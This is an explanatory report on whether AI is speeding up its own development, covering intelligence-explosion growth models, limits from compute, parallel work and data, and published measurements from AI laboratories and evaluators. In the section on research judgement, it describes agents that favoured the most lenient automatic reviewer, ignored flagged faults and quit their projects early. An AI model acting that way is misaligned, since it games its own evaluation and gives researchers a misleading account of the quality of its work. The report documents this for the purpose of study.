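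*E* = 2 / (1/*L* + 1/*K*)

With ten times as many researchers and the same computing, effort rises to 2 / (0.1 + 1) = 1.82. With an unlimited number of researchers it never exceeds 2. Because of this ceiling, better software can't keep accelerating progress by adding more AI researchers. An explosion would then require each discovery to make later ones so much easier that even a fixed number of human researchers would cause one, and past software progress doesn't fit that pattern. If labour can readily replace experiments, effort has no such ceiling and an explosion remains possible.

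Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how far labour can replace computing, but their results were inconclusive, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Chan and colleagues think the extent of substitution depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. Data selection gives some reason to think they don't, at least up to a point. In *DataDecide*, results from small models usually predicted which of two corpora would be better for a model about seven times as large. But nobody has published a comparable test at the size of a leading commercial model, where mistakes cost the most.

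Better software would reduce the computing power each experiment needs, but it would also make the final training run more productive. If laboratories use that gain to train more capable models, experiments may have to become more demanding at the same rate, offsetting the savings. AI researchers could still get around this by learning to predict more from small trials, or by finding improvements that need no experiments.

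Faster kernels get more computation out of a fixed supply of chips, but the possible gain is limited. Cunningham and colleagues note that a kernel running at 50 percent of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. They expect AI progress to come in "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves whatever is easy to test, then progress slows because other parts of the work haven't kept up. A spurt could be dramatic, and it could continue if AI learned to do the harder parts before the easy gains ran out.

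More capable AI also brings in money for more chips, which eases the shortage. But supplying those chips requires building factories and data centres, so this takes effect much more slowly than a change in software.

### The limits of parallel work

The growth model assumes that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same factor, however many there already are. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) argues that this can't be right. Trammell, who heads economics research at Epoch AI, gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of engineers with today's tools could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them, test them and then repeat.

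In AI research too, adding chips or researchers speeds up the work only so much. Extra chips can run more experiments at once, but they can't shorten a single experiment indefinitely, because each step of a training run depends on the one before. The largest training runs can take three months or more. Researchers also have to learn from each other's results and avoid duplicating work, since making the same discovery twice adds almost nothing.

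Trammell concludes that the outcome depends on how fast the tools for dividing up research improve:

- If they improve at least as fast as research effort grows, the usual model still holds.
- If they improve more slowly than that but faster than the technology as a whole, an explosion still happens but takes longer.
- If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it accelerate indefinitely.

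In this model, an *r* above 1 is necessary for an explosion but no longer enough. Trammell still thinks automating research will probably lead to a technological explosion, and gives the best arguments against the constraint. AIs doing research can start with identical knowledge, without years of training, and share every log and result. They may also become smarter as well as more numerous. At present, however, copies of one model tend to have the same ideas. Trammell proposes a test in which larger and larger groups of agents work on one problem for a fixed time, such as training a small language model more efficiently.

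The AI researcher Nathan Lambert makes a broader case for diminishing gains in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*. He agrees that AI is already helping to build better AI and expects rapid progress from it. But he thinks friction will grow as laboratories add agents and computing power, so progress will look more like a straight line than an exponential curve in hindsight. He gives three reasons.

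One is that agents are good at improving a single score, while the best researchers have to combine many ideas without making the model worse in some other way. He estimates that more than 90 percent of the difficulty in post-training lies in the last 1 to 3 percent of performance. During his doctorate, people were excited about AutoML, software that searched automatically for better model designs, but he says it never changed his job.

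Lambert also doubts that anyone can make good use of very large numbers of agents. A researcher with three or four agents gets much more done, and some can manage 30 or 40, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day. He expects AI managers to run into the same limit.

Finally, research computing costs billions of dollars, and people will keep arguing over who gets it. Lambert thinks companies are unlikely to let AI systems use it without human control.

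The best reply to Lambert is that the limits he describes may reflect current models more than AI research itself. The autonomous entry that won a track of the MLSys kernel contest chose its own next steps, and the gap between agents and human developers on PostTrainBench shrank by about half within months. Competition may also push companies to hand over more decisions to AI than they would like. But the kernel contest and PostTrainBench both have a clear score, and Lambert already expects agents to do well on such tasks.

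Toner and colleagues found this kind of stalemate throughout the workshop. When a model struggles to operate a mouse and keyboard, people who expect slow progress see a lack of general intelligence, while people who expect fast progress blame poor software tools. When AI automates more tasks, those who expect fast progress see acceleration, and the others reply that those tasks were unusually easy to define and check. New evidence may therefore not settle the disagreement until an explosion has started or failed to start.

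### Whether AI can learn from data it makes itself

Data is another possible limit. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. People may also struggle to write useful examples for models that outperform them. Progress may then depend on how far models can get with data they generate and check themselves.

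Transformer describes a dispute about this between Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, and Tom Reed, formerly of the research group GovAI. Davidson expects automated researchers to find a learning method that needs far less data. He argues that such a method must be possible because people already learn this way. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, many orders of magnitude less practice than Waymo's self-driving cars needed.

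On this view, AI would first master its own research, where code is easy to test and the experts work in the same building. If the same method then worked in law, games and drug discovery, it would probably work in other fields too. Developers would need only a small amount of real-world data from those fields, mainly to confirm that the method worked. Davidson also points to the billions of dollars companies already spend on data and expects that "the market economy will find a way."

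Reed replies that much of the necessary experience has never been recorded, so even an efficient learner couldn't learn from it. AI development requires people to judge which experiments are worth running, coordinate dozens of projects and operate enormous computing clusters. Much of the knowledge needed for this work exists only in people's heads, and some depends on studies that nobody has done yet.

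Companies could create those records, but Reed thinks it would take a long time. Suppose every employee of the chip maker TSMC wore a camera, explained their work aloud and answered an AI system's questions. He suspects that developers would need months of recordings before they could begin, that their first attempt would fail, and that they would then have to work out how to use this new kind of data. These delays could add several years to the process.

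Davidson's best reply is that AI research needs less of this than most fields. Laboratories own their code, their experiment logs and the conversations in which researchers decide what to do next, and agents can add to these records by running experiments. Reed's strongest counterargument is that the learning method Davidson expects would be a major new idea, and Reed thinks automated researchers will be worst at finding new paradigms. If he is right, AI that still needs the data can't be relied on to find the method that would remove that need.

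The results on synthetic data support Davidson's argument in programming and mathematics, where a verifier can reject wrong answers, and Reed's in skills such as running a company for decades, which no program can score quickly. The two disagree more about how long the process would take than about whether it is possible.

An explosion could also stay confined to AI research for some time. Cunningham and colleagues show that progress in algorithms could accelerate without a similar acceleration in AI's usefulness to the wider economy. Toner and colleagues describe the same possibility in terms of a shortage of "last-mile" data, the real-world data a model needs for a particular job. AI companies can easily collect data on AI research but not on manufacturing or medicine. Some workshop participants thought that a system able to automate AI research would obviously succeed in those fields too,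 while others thought it would need costly new data for each one. Davidson's argument predicts that models will learn new tasks from fewer examples as AI research becomes more automated, and Toner and colleagues suggest tracking whether this happens.

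## What has been measured of AI's effect on AI development

AI companies and outside evaluators have published figures on how much code AI writes, which tasks it completes, how well it judges what to try next, and how fast new models improve. The amount of code is the easiest to measure, but the speed of model improvement comes closest to showing whether AI is speeding up its own development. A high figure on one measure doesn't guarantee a high figure on the next.

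### Code written

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before Claude Code came out in February 2025. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Both figures come from *When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published in June.

These two figures together show a problem with counting lines. If engineers merged eight times as much code as before and Claude wrote 80 percent of it, the other 20 percent was still 1.6 times their previous total, even though engineers now mostly direct and review code instead of typing it. Anthropic explains that this remainder includes automatically generated files and some of Claude's lines that its tracking missed.

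Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Some of the code does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of 1,000. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. The fixes were useful, but they didn't save Anthropic four years of work, because nobody would have spent that long on them.

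Even if every line is as valuable as before, code is only part of research. As a simple example, suppose that a researcher's output depends on code *C* and other work *W* in this way:

output = *C*^(1/3) × *W*^(2/3)

If output rises with the cube root of the amount of code, eight times as much code doubles output when the amount of other work stays the same. If the new code is worth only four times as much as the old, output rises by a factor of about 1.6. Kwa, a researcher at METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated the gain at Anthropic using several standard economic models and got a factor above 2 with each (Kwa 2026). But Kwa assumed that the quality of the code hadn't changed, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

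Anthropic's staff gave a higher estimate in a March 2026 poll of 130 research employees, where the median answer was that Claude Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower. METR (2026) had already found an earlier survey of Anthropic staff to be weak evidence, partly because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing. Answers to such surveys depend heavily on how the questions are worded. In METR's (2026) own survey, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but put the gain in the value of the work at only 1.4 to 2 times.

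### Tasks completed

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) compares the running time of the coding agents in the company's research organisation, counted in eight-hour workdays, with the workdays of its staff. The agents' total was smaller than the staff's before June 2026, but by mid-August it was 3.1 times as large.

Agents therefore account for about three quarters of the combined hours, but this doesn't mean they did three quarters of the research. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that the total includes agents that run at the same time and agents started by other agents. Four agents left running for six hours count as three agent-workdays, even if the researcher gets only one usable result. OpenAI also counts anyone in its research organisation as a "researcher", including managers and people who build infrastructure.

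OpenAI had another agent estimate how often requests succeeded. Success rates generally rose between January and July 2026, but in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had to step in at least once. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. OpenAI nevertheless believes it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction.

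Anthropic reports a similar rise in Claude Code's success rate on the most open-ended requests, which reached 76 percent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Claude itself judged whether the requests had succeeded. In one case, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested one setting at a time and traced the crashes to a debugging flag in about two hours. An engineer would normally need two to three days.

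Success rates inside a company are hard to compare over time, because people give a better model harder work. METR avoids this by testing models on fixed tasks and timing skilled people on the same tasks. A model's time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. According to Anthropic, the time horizon of its models rose from about an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 in March 2025 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6 a year later, doubling about every four months. METR then put Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, near the limit of what its tasks could measure. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added tasks that take people far longer (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). They found that some abilities were still improving exponentially (reported in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains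 Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

A 50 percent success rate is low for unsupervised work. A model that completes each task half the time would finish a project of five such tasks in a row only about 3 percent of the time (0.5⁵), unless someone catches and fixes the failures. People also chose METR's tasks and knew what a right answer would look like, whereas in research, finding a task worth doing is often harder than doing it.

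### Research judgement

METR's November update also included tasks that software can't score. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Anthropic tried to measure judgement in its own researchers' work. It collected 129 moments from early 2026 in which a researcher working with Claude Code had taken an unhelpful detour. It showed various models the session up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared each answer with the researcher's choice. Opus 4.5, from November 2025, gave the better suggestion 51 percent of the time, and Mythos Preview, in April 2026, 64 percent.

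These were moments when the researcher had chosen badly. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice was already strong, the models did better only about 20 percent of the time. At rates of 64 and 20 percent, a model would have the better idea in most cases only if more than about 68 percent of researchers' decisions were bad (0.64 × 0.68 + 0.20 × 0.32 = 0.50). The trend from 51 to 64 percent is still a useful comparison between models, because they all faced the same moments.

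Models do better when they can test their choices against a score. In an Anthropic experiment from April 2026, Claude agents designed and ran experiments on how a weak model could supervise a stronger one. They closed 97 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 percent in about a week. The agents ran for 800 hours in total, roughly ten times what two people work in a week, and used about $18,000 of computing. People chose the problem and the scoring, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized production models.

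Agents did much worse when they had to produce a whole research paper. *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* (Buntz, 2026) describes a July study by researchers at Princeton, Stanford, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions. The researchers gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, with one agent assigned to each paper. Each agent had six days, a $3,000 budget for using the model, and additional computing for experiments. The original papers' authors reviewed the agents' papers, scored them 2 and 1 out of 6, and rejected both.

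The agents read the literature, set up the machines and ran hundreds of experiments without help, but they kept pursuing ideas that weren't working. Automatic reviewers pointed out many of the faults that human reviewers later found. The agents largely failed to correct these faults, and they gave the most weight to the most lenient automatic reviewer. Both agents stopped after spending less than half of their budget, one of them seven hours early and just after its own review had recommended rejection. In a separate run, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra made nearly all the same mistakes, except that it spent its full $3,000 budget in just over two days, with about 100 hours left.

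The study was small, the reviewers knew that a machine had written the papers, and members of the core team had publicly doubted that recursive self-improvement is near. The agents also had to submit a paper even if they had found nothing worth publishing. Still, how the agents used their budget and handled the reviews doesn't depend on a reviewer's taste. Anthropic's test of picking next steps didn't require a model to manage six days of work or decide whether a finished paper was good enough, so a model could do very well on that test and still be bad at abandoning a project.

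Outside evaluators also see limits in the newest models. METR (2026) examined Claude Mythos 5.2 in September and found it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest scores on Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

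### The speed of progress at Anthropic

Better judgement would speed up progress only if the laboratory also had the chips to act on it. Measuring how fast a company's models improve is one way to account for all such obstacles. METR did this in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal benchmark scores, computing and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees.

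METR's main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes models the company hasn't released. Since October 2025 the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other companies' models, the estimate fell to 1.4.

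The shape of the trend is uncertain too. LessWrong user dprkay (2026) redraws METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and suggests that scores jumped when the first Mythos model appeared, then rose 1.63 times as fast as before. A jump from one unusually good model would not by itself mean that progress keeps getting faster.

METR's researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. They tentatively credit AI with about 80 percent of the current acceleration, but think other causes probably mattered more in late 2025 (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Outsiders can't check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it made the redactions to protect information that could help other AI developers.

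New training methods can also speed up progress without help from AI. Epoch AI studied data from 2023 onward and found that progress had accelerated on three of four measures of AI capability, apparently because of models that reason in writing. Those models' scores rose roughly two to three times as fast as other models' scores. METR (2026) points out that estimating AI's share of progress requires estimating what human researchers and extra computing contributed, and that any acceleration shows up only after a finished model has the new abilities.

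Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that if AI has doubled the speed of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

The first step separates progress due to better methods from progress due to more computing. It assumes that each used to contribute half and that computing still grows at its old rate. To double the overall rate of progress, methods then have to contribute 1.5 instead of 0.5, so they must improve three times as fast. The second step assumes that the speed at which researchers find better methods depends on the square root of labour multiplied by experimental computing. To triple that speed with the same computing, labour has to be nine times as productive.

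The table applies the same steps to METR's range of estimates, assuming that AI caused all of the acceleration.

| Speed of overall progress | Labour speed-up if methods used to contribute half | Labour speed-up if they used to contribute two thirds |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.4 times | 1.3 times |
| 1.4 times | 3.2 times | 2.6 times |
| 2 times | 9 times | 6.3 times |
| 2.9 times | 23 times | 15 times |

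Cotra settles on about 10, because improvements become harder to find and the labour speed-up has to keep growing to sustain the new pace. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12. The two figures are close, but a small change in the calculation's starting point changes the result a lot, and people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

The uncertainty matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at a doubling of progress that AI could plausibly have caused. In August, the company reported publicly that the speed-up was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) states that METR used figures from the private version of that report to calculate that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. No available measurement is precise enough to tell 1.97 from 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in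 Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### Google's two accounts

In October 2026, by contrast, Google DeepMind reported that it had found no significant speed-up in its AI progress. Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, according to the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, which covers a model released that month.

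Yet AI was writing more than 75 percent of the laboratory's production code. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) adds that the share of code changes with heavy AI involvement rose from about 44 percent in April to 91 percent in September. About 88 percent of changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from a person. Google and Anthropic had AI write a similar share of their code, but only Anthropic's index showed a clear acceleration. The indexes differ, so this doesn't prove that Anthropic uses AI better, but it does show that little can be inferred from the share of AI-written code alone.

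In an interview published on November 29, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities. He used the term broadly to mean AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors.

The two accounts are compatible if he meant that AI contributes a lot to each new model. Suppose improvements have become harder to find, and matching last year's pace now takes twice as much research labour. If AI supplies the extra labour, it is a major factor in every gain, but the index rises no faster than before. The interview also covered Google's faster release schedule. Google launched four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18, but a company can release models more often without improving them faster.

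If Kavukcuoglu meant that AI had raised the pace of improvement itself, his statement conflicts with Google's findings for models up to Argon. AI's contribution could have grown since then, but Google has not published the index scores for later models that would show whether it has. For now, the October finding is the better evidence because it rests on a measurement.

### Data and framework work on their own

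Almost none of these figures separate data work or training software from the rest of AI development. Anthropic's and Google's code counts mix training code with code for products. OpenAI sorts its agents' output into Epoch AI's six phases of research, but the "Build" phase combines code and datasets. OpenAI does say that code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January 2026. It also reports that fewer researchers now ask colleagues for help with infrastructure, and that one team has stopped holding help sessions. Both changes suggest that agents have taken over some support work, though OpenAI doesn't say how much time this saves.

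Randomised trials could isolate one kind of work, but they have become hard to run. METR used to have software developers do some tasks with AI and others without it. METR (2026) reports that by February 2026, more developers were refusing to do half of their work without AI, even for $50 an hour. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants also said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without it. The trials therefore missed the people and tasks that AI probably helped most.

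METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot, published on November 30, in which all participants used AI. METR randomly assigned each to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave them eight hours of active work to speed up a fine-tuning script, which trains an existing model further. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so the newer model made them 1.8 times as fast.

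METR's pilot is the clearest published measurement of how much a better model helps people with training code. Anthropic's speed test also isolates training code, but it measures what a model can do by itself. The pilot compared two models, so its result doesn't show how much either helps compared with no AI. The script was also a single, well-defined program with an easily measured running time. Nobody seems to have published a similar trial for data work, in which researchers using different models would each build a dataset and be compared by the scores of models trained on those datasets.
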